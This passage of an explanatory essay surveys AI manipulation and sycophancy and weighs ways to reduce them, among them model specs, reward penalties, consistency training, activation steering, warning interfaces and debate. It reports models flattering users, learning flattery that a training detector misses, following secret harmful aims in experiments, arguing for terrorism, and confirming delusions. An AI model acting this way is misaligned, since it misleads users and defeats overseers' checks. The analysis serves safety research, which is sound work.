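People could read every flagged answer and throw out the false alarms. With 2,078 flags per 100,000 answers, this is a lot of work but feasible for a sample. It works well if people can recognise manipulation, but experts and laypeople couldn't agree on the difficult cases. It also wouldn't find the 20 manipulative answers that the detector missed. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but would probably miss more manipulative answers.

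### Manipulation without cues

Counting cues can't catch manipulation by omission, because the answer misleads through what it leaves out. In the DeepMind study's money experiment, people read cards listing three advantages of one fund and three drawbacks of a second. Afterward, 35% of those who had preferred the second fund switched to the first, although some of them might have changed their minds anyway. An assistant could write an equally one-sided answer in which every statement was true and nothing appealed to fear or guilt, and its cue count would be zero.

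To catch an omission, a tester has to know what the answer should have included. For common questions about medical treatments or investments, experts could write a list. For other questions, a tester could ask the model to argue for a risky fund, then for a safer one, and then to answer neutrally. If the neutral answer contains nearly the same facts as the case for the risky fund, the answer is one-sided. This test could be useful, but the tester has to guess which way the model might be leaning.

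Influence spread over many conversations is even harder to detect. An assistant might slightly favour renting over buying a home whenever the subject comes up. If each answer moved the user by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, 50 conversations would move the user by 10 points, assuming the effects add up. In the conversations that Shen and colleagues collected, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, a tester studying single conversations would need about 190,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points.

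The effects may not accumulate, since persuasion by AI faded considerably within months in the experiments against human experts. But participants in those experiments had at most a few conversations, while someone who uses an assistant every day gets constant reminders. Shen et al. and Hackenburg et al. both say that researchers still need to study repeated conversations. The judge in the DeepMind study looked for cues in individual responses, so it would probably have passed all 50 answers about renting.

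## Methods for making models manipulate less, and what they cost

Developers can't yet detect manipulation reliably, but they have several ways to make it rarer. They can train a model to follow written rules, change what the training rewards, adjust the model's internal activity, or check its answers before users act on them. They can also have two persuaders argue against each other and let people judge between them.

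### Written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing how their models should behave. A developer can train a model to follow such a document by having it criticise and rewrite its own answers according to the rules, then training it to imitate the rewritten versions. The developer can also have a second model compare pairs of new answers by the same rules, and use its choices in place of human ratings in preference training. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 and called it Constitutional AI.

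OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 because, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains what OpenAI means by each. Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

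Some of the more specific rules target flattery and slant. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage where OpenAI warns against optimising for immediate approval. The model should also consider how a user might respond to relevant facts or more time to think, for instance before sending an angry email. This is close to the standard of what a listener would endorse on reflection. The model can mention those facts or suggest waiting, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

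In another example, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should still report what both supporters and critics think. Users and developers can request a particular perspective, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports, but the model shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. Customers of a shop that requests a slant may not know about it, unlike users who request one themselves.

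OpenAI's rules also protect people outside the conversation. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case where a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model is not allowed to invent a death in the family. It has to tell the user that it failed and ask whether they will pay.

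The firmest commitment, which is also the narrowest, is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The company promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and thezvi reports that the new version keeps these red lines. An assistant that makes one user feel guilty in an ordinary chat probably wouldn't cross them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in its current style in January 2026, lets Claude change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and with appeals to emotion or self-interest if these are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude should also be suspicious of any influence it has on someone that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. Under these rules, Claude could describe emphysema to the smoker in frightening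 detail, but it couldn't give the rail customer a list of selected plane crashes. A business can restrict what Claude does for its customers, but it can't have Claude manipulate them against their own interests. Claude can still write a persuasive essay on request, because the honesty rules cover only what it sincerely asserts.

The two companies permit and forbid much the same things, but thezvi points out that OpenAI mostly writes rules for action, while Anthropic emphasises character. Rules are easier to test. A description of good character might carry over better to cases nobody anticipated, though it also leaves more to the model's interpretation. thezvi also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in hard cases. The Supreme Court example fits this criticism, since hardly anyone would defend secretly slanting the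 news for Democrats. It is harder to decide which of the critics' arguments to leave out of a short answer.

Written rules aren't enough by themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec of 11 April 2025 contained a rule against sycophancy, which the company linked to when it explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update released about two weeks later. The updated model flattered people despite the rule, apparently because other parts of its training rewarded flattery. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI has since developed for how well its models follow the Spec. OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

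### Changing what training rewards

The simplest change is to give users' ratings less weight. In the made-up example of the GPT-4o update, the model flattered people 62% of the time when the main signal and the thumbs ratings had equal weights. Giving the thumbs ratings a quarter of the weight lowers this to about 22%, and a tenth lowers it to about 9%. Ignoring the ratings lowers it to 5%, but the developer then loses whatever else users were reporting, such as code that didn't run.

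A developer can also penalise sycophancy directly. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. The average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In a preliminary sample of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. This is good evidence that a developer can make sycophancy much rarer in a popular product, although OpenAI measured the results itself and such scores count only the sycophancy that the scorer recognises.

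That limitation matters more once a developer trains against the score. Suppose, in the example with equal weights, that a detector recognises 80% of flattering answers and never flags a plain one. The developer subtracts 0.5 from the reward of every answer it flags. The same formula as before then gives:

| | Flattery the detector recognises | Flattery it misses | All flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
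| Without the penalty | 50% of answers | 12% | 62% |
| With the penalty | 0.7% | 25% | 25% |

The penalty removes more than half of the flattery, but the developer, looking at the detector's results, would think that almost all of it had disappeared. The kind of flattery the detector misses has doubled, because it is still rewarded while the kind it catches is penalized. Williams and Carroll's filter had the same weakness.

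On 29 October 2026, eighteen months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and use less "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The change applied to people on the Free and Go plans and those who weren't signed in, but not to the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. A model that uses less flattering language doesn't necessarily agree with users less.

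Paying experts to check explanations addresses manipulation more directly than asking raters which answer they liked. An expert can judge whether an explanation is right and whether it leaves out something that would change a sensible reader's decision. The list of plane crashes would fail the second test. But Barnes's figures show that the same money buys far fewer checks than ratings. A developer should probably spend it on subjects such as medicine and personal finance, where experts largely agree on what an answer should include and a misleading one can do serious damage.

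Another method trains a model to give the same answer whatever the user believes. The developer first asks a question neutrally and keeps the model's answer. The developer then asks it again with an opinion attached ("I think it's B, but I'm not sure") and trains the model to repeat its first answer. Nobody has to know the right answer, so the training examples are easy to produce. Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 this way in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. On new tasks, the model's reasoning followed the user's suggestion 86% less often. The training also reduced other kinds of bias it hadn't covered, by an average of 37%. Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) that similar training made newer models less sycophantic too.

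If the neutral answer is wrong, however, this training teaches the model to repeat the mistake more consistently. It also has no effect on a slant that is the same for everybody, such as slightly favouring renting whenever anyone asks about housing. And some differences between answers are desirable. The assistant should ignore a user's hunch about a drug but not his mention of a kidney disease, so the developer has to decide which facts about a user should affect its answers.

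### Giving no credit for changing the user

All these methods still reward a model for producing an answer that somebody scores highly, no matter how the answer earns that score. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a different objective in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The developer draws a diagram of how the system's actions cause its reward and marks some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning the system shouldn't use them as a means to an end. The system then gets credit only for effects on the reward that don't pass through the delicate parts.

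Suppose a user asks for advice on a business plan and rates the answer. The rating is the sum of how useful the advice is and how confident the user feels afterwards. The answer can then raise the rating directly, by being useful, or indirectly, by making the user feel confident.

| | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 6 | 5 |
| User's confidence afterwards | 2 | 4 |
| Actual rating | 8 | 9 |
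| Rating if confidence had stayed at 2 | 8 | 7 |

Ordinary training favours the flattering answer, which scores 9 to the plain answer's 8. If the developer marks the user's confidence as delicate, the objective uses the last row, which gives the score each answer would have received if it hadn't affected confidence. The plain answer then scores higher, 8 to 7. The model can still raise someone's confidence as a side effect, but the objective doesn't reward it for doing so.

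The comparison could let a person's confidence change as it would have without the flattery, rather than treat him as he was at the start. The objective can then account for the writer who decides halfway through that he'd rather write for fun, if that change would have happened anyway. But this doesn't help with the user who asked for help learning to enjoy poetry, because the assistant is supposed to cause that change.

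Specifying which path to forbid is hard. Explaining a flaw in the business plan helps the user only by changing what they believe, so if the developer marks all beliefs as delicate, the model gets no more reward for the best explanation than for saying nothing. If the developer marks only the user's confidence as delicate, the model gets no reward for reassuring someone whose plan is good, and it can still mislead people about the size of the market. The developer would need to separate belief changes that come about through reasons from those that don't, and philosophers still disagree about that distinction.

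The proposal is also hard to apply because nobody can observe the last row of the table. A user who has read the flattering answer can't report how he would have rated it with his confidence unchanged. The developer has to estimate that rating with a model of how users react, and an error in the model could restore the incentive to manipulate. So the proposal is more useful for defining that incentive precisely than for training today's assistants.

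### Adjusting the model's internal activity

While a language model writes, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, described an automatic way to find such a pattern for a trait such as sycophancy. They gave a model instructions to be sycophantic and then instructions not to be, and had it answer the same questions both times. The average activations for the sycophantic answers minus the average for the others give the persona vector:

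v = mean(activations, sycophantic) − mean(activations, not sycophantic)

One way to make a model less sycophantic is to find a direction in its activations that corresponds to sycophancy and subtract a multiple of it as the model writes. In tests on two small open models, this reduced sycophancy, but strong adjustments also made the models worse at general knowledge questions.

The researchers got better results by adding the vector while training a model on data that would normally have made it more sycophantic, then removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the sycophancy needed to fit the data, training changed the weights less in that direction. The resulting models were less sycophantic and kept more of their general ability. The same vectors can flag training examples likely to teach sycophancy, which could help with the highly sycophantic example answers that Yang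 and colleagues found.

The method is limited by the examples used to define the trait. A vector made from gushing agreement may be largely unrelated to paltering or one-sided lists of facts. Chang and colleagues found that adjusting a small model's activity towards sycophancy hardly changed how often it tried to persuade people, which suggests that this is a real problem. If the vector partly represents agreement in general, subtracting it could also make a model dispute things the user got right.

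### Checking answers and warning users

A developer can leave the model unchanged and check its answers. A classifier can block an answer it considers manipulative, or a second model can rewrite it. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that rational persuasion and manipulation often occur together, as when a fitness coach gives sound evidence for exercise and also shames a client about his body. Rewriting seems better in such cases, because blocking the whole answer would remove the evidence too. Rewriting is easy when the manipulation is confined to particular sentences, such as ones that create false urgency, because the second model can delete them. If an answer misleads by listing plane crashes without the crash rate, the second model has to either delete the list or notice that the rate is missing and look it up. Every check also makes the user wait, because the system has to finish a draft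 before checking it.

Alternatively, the system can show the answer and warn the user. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that labels manipulative tactics during a conversation. After the assistant's third reply, the user sees a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and a short tutorial on the labels. From then on, a small tag under a reply shows whether it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it might work on the user, and the hidden aim it may serve.

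The design came partly from interviews with 12 people who tried an early version. They rarely used a panel that listed every tactic and aim detected so far, and found it overwhelming. They liked the small tags. One recalled feeling that the chatbot was pushing but not knowing how.

For the main experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with a secret harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. They rated a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction, even though the interface never told people what to do. People with the interface simply carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the assistant's motives in only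 4.6%. They were much more likely to argue with its advice than to challenge its motives.

The warnings didn't reduce the influence to zero. Based on the standard error Smith and colleagues report, the remaining shift was probably between 0.4 and 6.2 points. People also planned to follow the advice somewhat less, but their plans changed less than their opinion of the assistant's ethics did. Everyone with the interface got the notice, the tags and the explanations together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The opening notice alone might have caused much of the effect.

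A more serious problem is that the interface identified tactics by reading the assistant's plan. The researchers had told the assistant to choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply. A real product would have to identify tactics from the conversation alone, and the researchers tried this without success. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect). A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than chance would predict (0.01 to 0.11). Reading the plan works for an assistant instructed to manipulate, but an assistant that has learned from ratings to flatter people may have no such plan.

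Warnings can also make people distrust good advice. People with the interface rated the assistant's good intentions 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 without it. The lower rating was appropriate because the assistant's intentions were bad, but nobody in the experiment used the interface with an honest assistant. With the imaginary detector described earlier, about 96% of the warnings would be attached to clean answers, and users might stop trusting the assistant altogether or stop reading the warnings. Smith and colleagues also worry that an interface like this could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative assistant, when they would do better to leave.

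### Setting persuaders against each other

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge and training them by rewarding whichever convinces the judge. This rewards persuasion, but the hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

The prosecutor's example gives some support for this. His investigation flagged 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, and the judge convicted all 60. A defence lawyer who can order any further test, but must report the result truthfully, could change that by proving just one flagged defendant guilty. Only 29 of the remaining 59 would then be guilty, slightly less than half, so the judge would acquit all 59. The prosecutor then has a reason to reveal more, and so does the defence after that. Whenever the judge is unsure about a defendant,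 one side can gain from another test, so the testing stops only when the judge knows who is guilty, even though neither lawyer cares about the truth.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about long stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judges quotes that a program had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Language models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because persuasiveness has often reduced accuracy elsewhere.

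But each question had a right answer, and the quotations gave the judges reliable evidence. A debate about whether to leave a job has neither. The contest between lawyers also works only because the lawyers want opposite things. Two assistants from rival laptop shops would disagree about which laptop to buy, but neither would suggest keeping the old one. Two copies of the same model may also overlook the same fact.

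Debate lets an opponent point out manipulative tactics, but it is poorly suited to avoiding manipulation entirely, because each debater may use whatever sways the judge, including guilt trips and long lists of doubtful claims. Users also have to read two cases where one answer might have been enough, so debate makes more sense for serious decisions, such as whether to have surgery, than for minor ones, such as what to have for dinner. Developers could spare users the extra reading by using debates only in training, to help raters judge answers that they can't check themselves.

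### What users lose

Some of these methods make an assistant less pleasant to use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower users' satisfaction.

Warmth is the hardest quality to preserve when making a model less manipulative. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained five models to answer more warmly, then tested them on factual questions, conspiracy theories and medical advice. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

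The study covers only models made warmer by this kind of training, so it doesn't establish that a reliable model has to be cold. Warmth and agreement probably occur together in most of the text that models learn from, since people comforting a friend don't usually correct him at the same time. Training on answers that both comfort and correct might separate warmth from agreement, as Sun and Wang's instructions to a chatbot partly did.

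The other costs differ from method to method.

| Cost | Where it comes from | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Blandness | Rewriting, and rules that a model applies too broadly | Vivid examples help people understand, as with the effects of a stroke |
| Hedging | Rules about balance and uncertainty | A reader may miss the one caveat that matters among ten that don't |
| Needless contradiction | Heavy penalties for agreement, or subtracting too much of a persona vector | Users who are right get worse answers |
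| Lost warmth | Penalties for flattery that also punish kindness | People who want comfort may go to a more flattering assistant |
| Slower answers | Classifiers, rewriting and debate | Users may turn the checks off if they can |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show how such drawbacks influence a product. In January 2026, the company reduced the time that one of its models spends thinking, after finding that users prefer faster responses. In March, it responded to user feedback by cutting "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing from another model. Two weeks later, it also reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which are a mild form of pressure to keep reading. These changes may all have been improvements, and many caveats are unnecessary. But a developer who removes whatever annoys users is back to training on approval, and could remove a caveat that users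 dislike but need.

### Could any of these methods support "never"?

Consistency training and penalties for sycophancy have the best evidence that they make a fault rarer in the model itself. Warnings protected people well in an experiment where the interface had information about what the assistant was doing. Combining methods should help more than using any one alone, but less than their separate results suggest.

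Suppose that one in 1,000 answers is manipulative, that training removes 70% of these, and that a check on the output catches 80% of what is left. Out of 100 million answers, 6,000 manipulative ones would reach users. This assumes the check works as well on the remaining cases as on the original ones. If the developer used the same detector in training, it will miss most of the remaining cases. In the penalty example, it would catch less than 3% of the remaining flattery, and at that rate about 29,000 manipulative answers would reach users. A developer should therefore keep at least one good detector out of training and use it only for checking.

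None of these methods can eliminate manipulation, because each either changes how likely a model is to manipulate or relies on someone recognising manipulation afterwards. A path-specific objective comes closest in principle, since it could completely remove the incentive to manipulate. But a model without that incentive can still manipulate by accident, or because it learned to from its pre-training text.

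Developers can rule out some narrower kinds of manipulation entirely by withholding the information they depend on. An assistant with no access to earlier conversations can't slant an answer to suit the politics a user mentioned last month. But it also can't remember that she wants predictable working hours when it helps her compare two job offers, a use of memory that OpenAI recommends in the new Spec. Similarly, a shop could leave its profit margins out of an assistant's instructions so that the assistant can't base its recommendations on them.

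Companies can also make absolute promises about what their own staff do. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use its standing instructions in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity. It can keep this promise without exception because people write those instructions and others can read them before they take effect. The promise doesn't cover any slant the model picked up in training.

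## Persuasion that users ask for

People often ask a chat assistant to persuade somebody, sometimes themselves. A smoker may want to be talked out of the next cigarette, or a student may want the best case against her own view of nuclear power. Others want a text that will persuade someone else, such as a cover letter or a campaign leaflet. An assistant that only informed would be of little use to any of them, so a developer who wants a model never to manipulate has to decide what it may do when a user asks for persuasion.

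### What the user consents to

There is a simple argument that persuasion on request can't be manipulation. The smoker chose the goal himself. He knows that the assistant will try to influence him, and roughly how, so nothing is hidden. He can also stop the persuasion whenever he likes.

The argument is partly right. An assistant that reminded a man every evening, without being asked, that he might not live to see his grandchildren grow up would be pressuring him, and by some definitions manipulating him. If he had asked for the reminders, the assistant would be coaching him, like a personal trainer whose client pays her to shout.

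But consenting to a goal doesn't mean consenting to every means of reaching it. Suppose the assistant tells the smoker, without any grounds, that his cough is an early sign of emphysema. He might quit and be healthier for it, but he would still have good reason to be angry when he found out, because he asked for help with quitting and the assistant lied to him. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, this is a process harm with a good outcome.

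The smoker could agree in advance to let the coach lie about his health, but then he would have reason to doubt everything it says on the subject, including the parts that are true. If the lie works only because he has forgotten the agreement, his consent doesn't count for much. Volunteers in a drug trial also agree to have something kept from them when they accept that they may get a dummy pill, but they know exactly what the doctors are withholding.

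He may also change his mind at eleven at night, when he wants a cigarette and tells the assistant to shut up. A developer would struggle to decide whether the assistant should obey, but the assistant can easily ask him beforehand. For example, he could tell it to ignore the first "stop" of an evening and obey the second.

Liking flattery is even further from consenting to it. Just over half of the people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the agreeing assistant, but nobody had told them which one it was, so at most they had agreed to a pleasant conversation. Someone who asks for encouragement isn't asking for false praise either. The coach can tell the smoker that nine days is his longest attempt so far, if that is true. If a writer says "I've had a terrible day, so just tell me what you liked about the story", an assistant can do that without inventing anything, and the writer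 knows that it is leaving out the faults.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Challenging even stubborn beliefs doesn't require tricks. In experiments from 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with a language model substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction was still there two months later. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they ran new experiments to find out why.

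American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model condensed each person's answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against the theory, responding to each person's evidence, and participants rated the statement again. The first experiment, with 1,290 people, changed one feature at a time.

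| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Open about its aim | People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Informing | The model had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Short | The model wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

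Only the version without facts did clearly worse. It used stories and appeals to feelings instead, and 91% of its first messages included an appeal to think about those affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it may have missed a small weakening of the effect from being open about the aim. But Costello and colleagues estimate at least a 97% probability, for each of the other versions, that it kept at least half of the effect. The informing version also made much less effort to build rapport and wasn't visibly less effective. The short version made about a third fewer factual claims than the baseline, which counts against the idea that people simply take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

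In the second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who chatted about something unrelated. Of those who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it. A single message written for the person, with no conversation, still lowered belief by 11.8 points.

It's hard to call this manipulation, because the model gave people reasons they could examine and reject, and most still believed their theory afterwards, though less firmly on average. But consent can't be what makes it acceptable, because people signed up without knowing the study concerned conspiracy theories, and the baseline group had no warning that the model would try to change their minds. A persuader hardly needs permission to give sound reasons, and permission doesn't excuse lying.

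Whether such a conversation helps the person also depends on whether the model is right. Some conspiracies are real, and a model could use the same method to talk someone out of a true belief. The person might not notice, since people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were bad at spotting inaccurate claims. "Facts" in these experiments also covers several things, including cited sources and precise details, and a dishonest persuader can fake all of them.

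### Writing for someone else to read

The consent argument doesn't work for advertisements and campaign leaflets, because their readers didn't ask for them. But readers usually know what they are reading. A hiring manager expects a cover letter to leave out the applicant's failures, so a letter that lists only strengths hardly misleads her. A fake customer review, by contrast, works only if readers think its author has nothing to gain.

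Suppose a shopkeeper with 500 items in his warehouse asks an AI assistant for an advertisement that says "only two left". The shopkeeper is manipulating his customers. If the assistant knows about the 500, it is like a copywriter who knowingly writes a lie for a client, and few people would call that copywriter innocent. Usually the assistant doesn't know how many are left, but it can ask or leave a blank for the true number, and neither would hurt an honest shopkeeper.

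So a model that writes advertisements can still be non-manipulative in a limited sense, by looking for true reasons to buy the product and refusing to write things that would be wrong whatever the facts are, such as fake reviews. On Klenk's view this is enough, as with the poster for a new medicine. But the model can't guarantee that nobody will use its text to manipulate people, since the shopkeeper can fill in the blank with a false number.

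A developer can also have the model refuse to argue for some causes. To test this, FAR.AI instructed ten models to persuade a user of 600 claims (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, *It's the Thought that Counts*, 2025). The claims were split evenly into six categories, from harmless opinions ("cake is better than pie") to incitement to serious crimes. GPT-4o played the user, who started out rejecting the claim, and also judged whether each reply attempted to persuade.

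All ten models argued for every harmless fact and opinion. Only the Claude models refused some of the controversial claims and some of those about undermining human control of AI. On the plainly harmful claims, the results varied widely:

- Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet refused nearly all requests on subjects such as human trafficking and torture.
- GPT-4.1 refused outright on human trafficking but argued for more than 15% of the claims in some other groups, such as physical violence.
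- Claude 4 Opus made an attempt in about 30% of cases.
- GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in most cases.
- GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on most of the harmful subjects.

One reply from Gemini 2.0 Flash encouraged a user to consider joining the terrorist group ISIS. The instructions described the exercise as a research study, which may have made some models more likely to comply, and developers have since replaced these models. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that after FAR.AI told Google about the results, a later version of Gemini 2.5 became more than 50 percentage points less likely to argue for extreme claims. Apparently, part of the problem was that nobody had tested for it.

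These tests measure whether a model will argue for a cause, but reveal little about how it argues. A patient explanation that light travels faster than sound counts as an attempt to persuade, and so would a threat. A model could refuse to argue for any of the 100 harmful causes and still use guilt trips when asked to sell shoes. Kowal and colleagues also tried to grade how hard the models were pushing. The judge matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 84% of messages when it only had to decide whether a message attempted to persuade. But when GPT-4o was told to persuade at one of three strengths, the judge identified the right strength only 58% of the time.

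### Persuading the writer

A user who wants help persuading other people may end up changing their own mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and that researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected people's views as well as their writing.

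*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain how this happens, using interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. People often started reading suggestions before they had worked out what they thought, and then elaborated on the ideas in them. They didn't notice the influence, and they felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

Editing the text may not protect users much. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases. In about half of those, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

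Some of these users may have been right that the text expressed their own view, since a good writer can put your view better than you can. But a text that expresses your opinion well feels much the same as one that has shifted it slightly. These users asked only for help with wording, so they didn't consent to having their opinions influenced, even if they like the result. An assistant could reduce the problem by asking for the user's position and reasons before it suggests anything. This might not be enough, because a polished paragraph can still go beyond the notes it came from.

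### Is it paternalistic to withhold flattery?

A developer who trains a model to flatter less overrides a preference that many users show in their ratings. Nobody makes adults choose the most accurate friends or newspapers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a ChatGPT user who compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent yanking the plate away". The usual reply is that people's choices in the moment don't reflect their interests, as when they praise an answer that left them with a false belief.

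Both sides have a point, but about different users. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. A man who asks whether his manuscript is ready, and believes the answer is sincere, has chosen to hear an opinion. An assistant that honestly tells him the middle chapters drag is giving him what he chose, so it isn't being paternalistic. The charge of paternalism is stronger when a user knows that a companion app will admire whatever he does, wants that admiration, and loses it because the developer disapproves.

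In that case the developer needs a better reason than disapproval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave one in an August 2025 post quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*. He wrote that if someone is "in a mentally fragile state and prone to delusion", the AI shouldn't reinforce it. Such a person can hardly give informed consent to having a delusion confirmed. The *Wall Street Journal* analyzed 96,000 published ChatGPT conversations and found dozens where ChatGPT made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. People choose which conversations to publish, so we can't infer from this how common the problem is.

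Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that Altman thought "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. With 700 million people using it each week, even 0.1% would be 700,000. Restricting everybody to protect them affects a lot of people who don't need the protection. If the rule applies only to fragile users, it relies on the model's estimates of people's mental health, which many would find more intrusive than a slightly less warm assistant.

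Reducing an assistant's flattery can lower the amount users get overall even if, as one practical objection predicts, those who want flattery go elsewhere. Suppose an assistant flatters people in 30% of its answers and the developer cuts this to 10%, but a tenth of the users leave for a rival that does it in 50%. The original users now get flattery in 14% of answers on average (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%). Half of them would have to leave before the average returned to 30%. Still, the people who leave may be the ones flattery harms most, and losing a tenth of its customers would worry any company.

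### The GPT-4o protests

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period (Willison, 2025). Many users found the new model cold, and *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes a backlash. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Altman told reporters that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout".

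OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. More than 20,000 people had reportedly signed a petition to keep it. Some users in China threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and others wrote to investors such as Microsoft, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. OpenAI didn't reverse its decision this time, but the campaign was still going eight months later, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), and one supporter had proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights.

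The first episode is good evidence of commercial pressure, because OpenAI reversed a decision about its main product within days, and the new model was less sycophantic than the old one. But OpenAI could resist the pressure once it had alternatives ready and few people were still using GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still used it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calculates that this is about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) starts from 800 million users and gets 800,000.

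The 0.1% also understates how popular the model was with people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, then 2% of paying users still picked GPT-4o every day.

Lawsuits can also give a company a financial reason to worry about an assistant that agrees too readily. Clubic reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over deaths, some involving people who had discussed suicide with GPT-4o at length. A lawsuit doesn't prove that the model caused a death.

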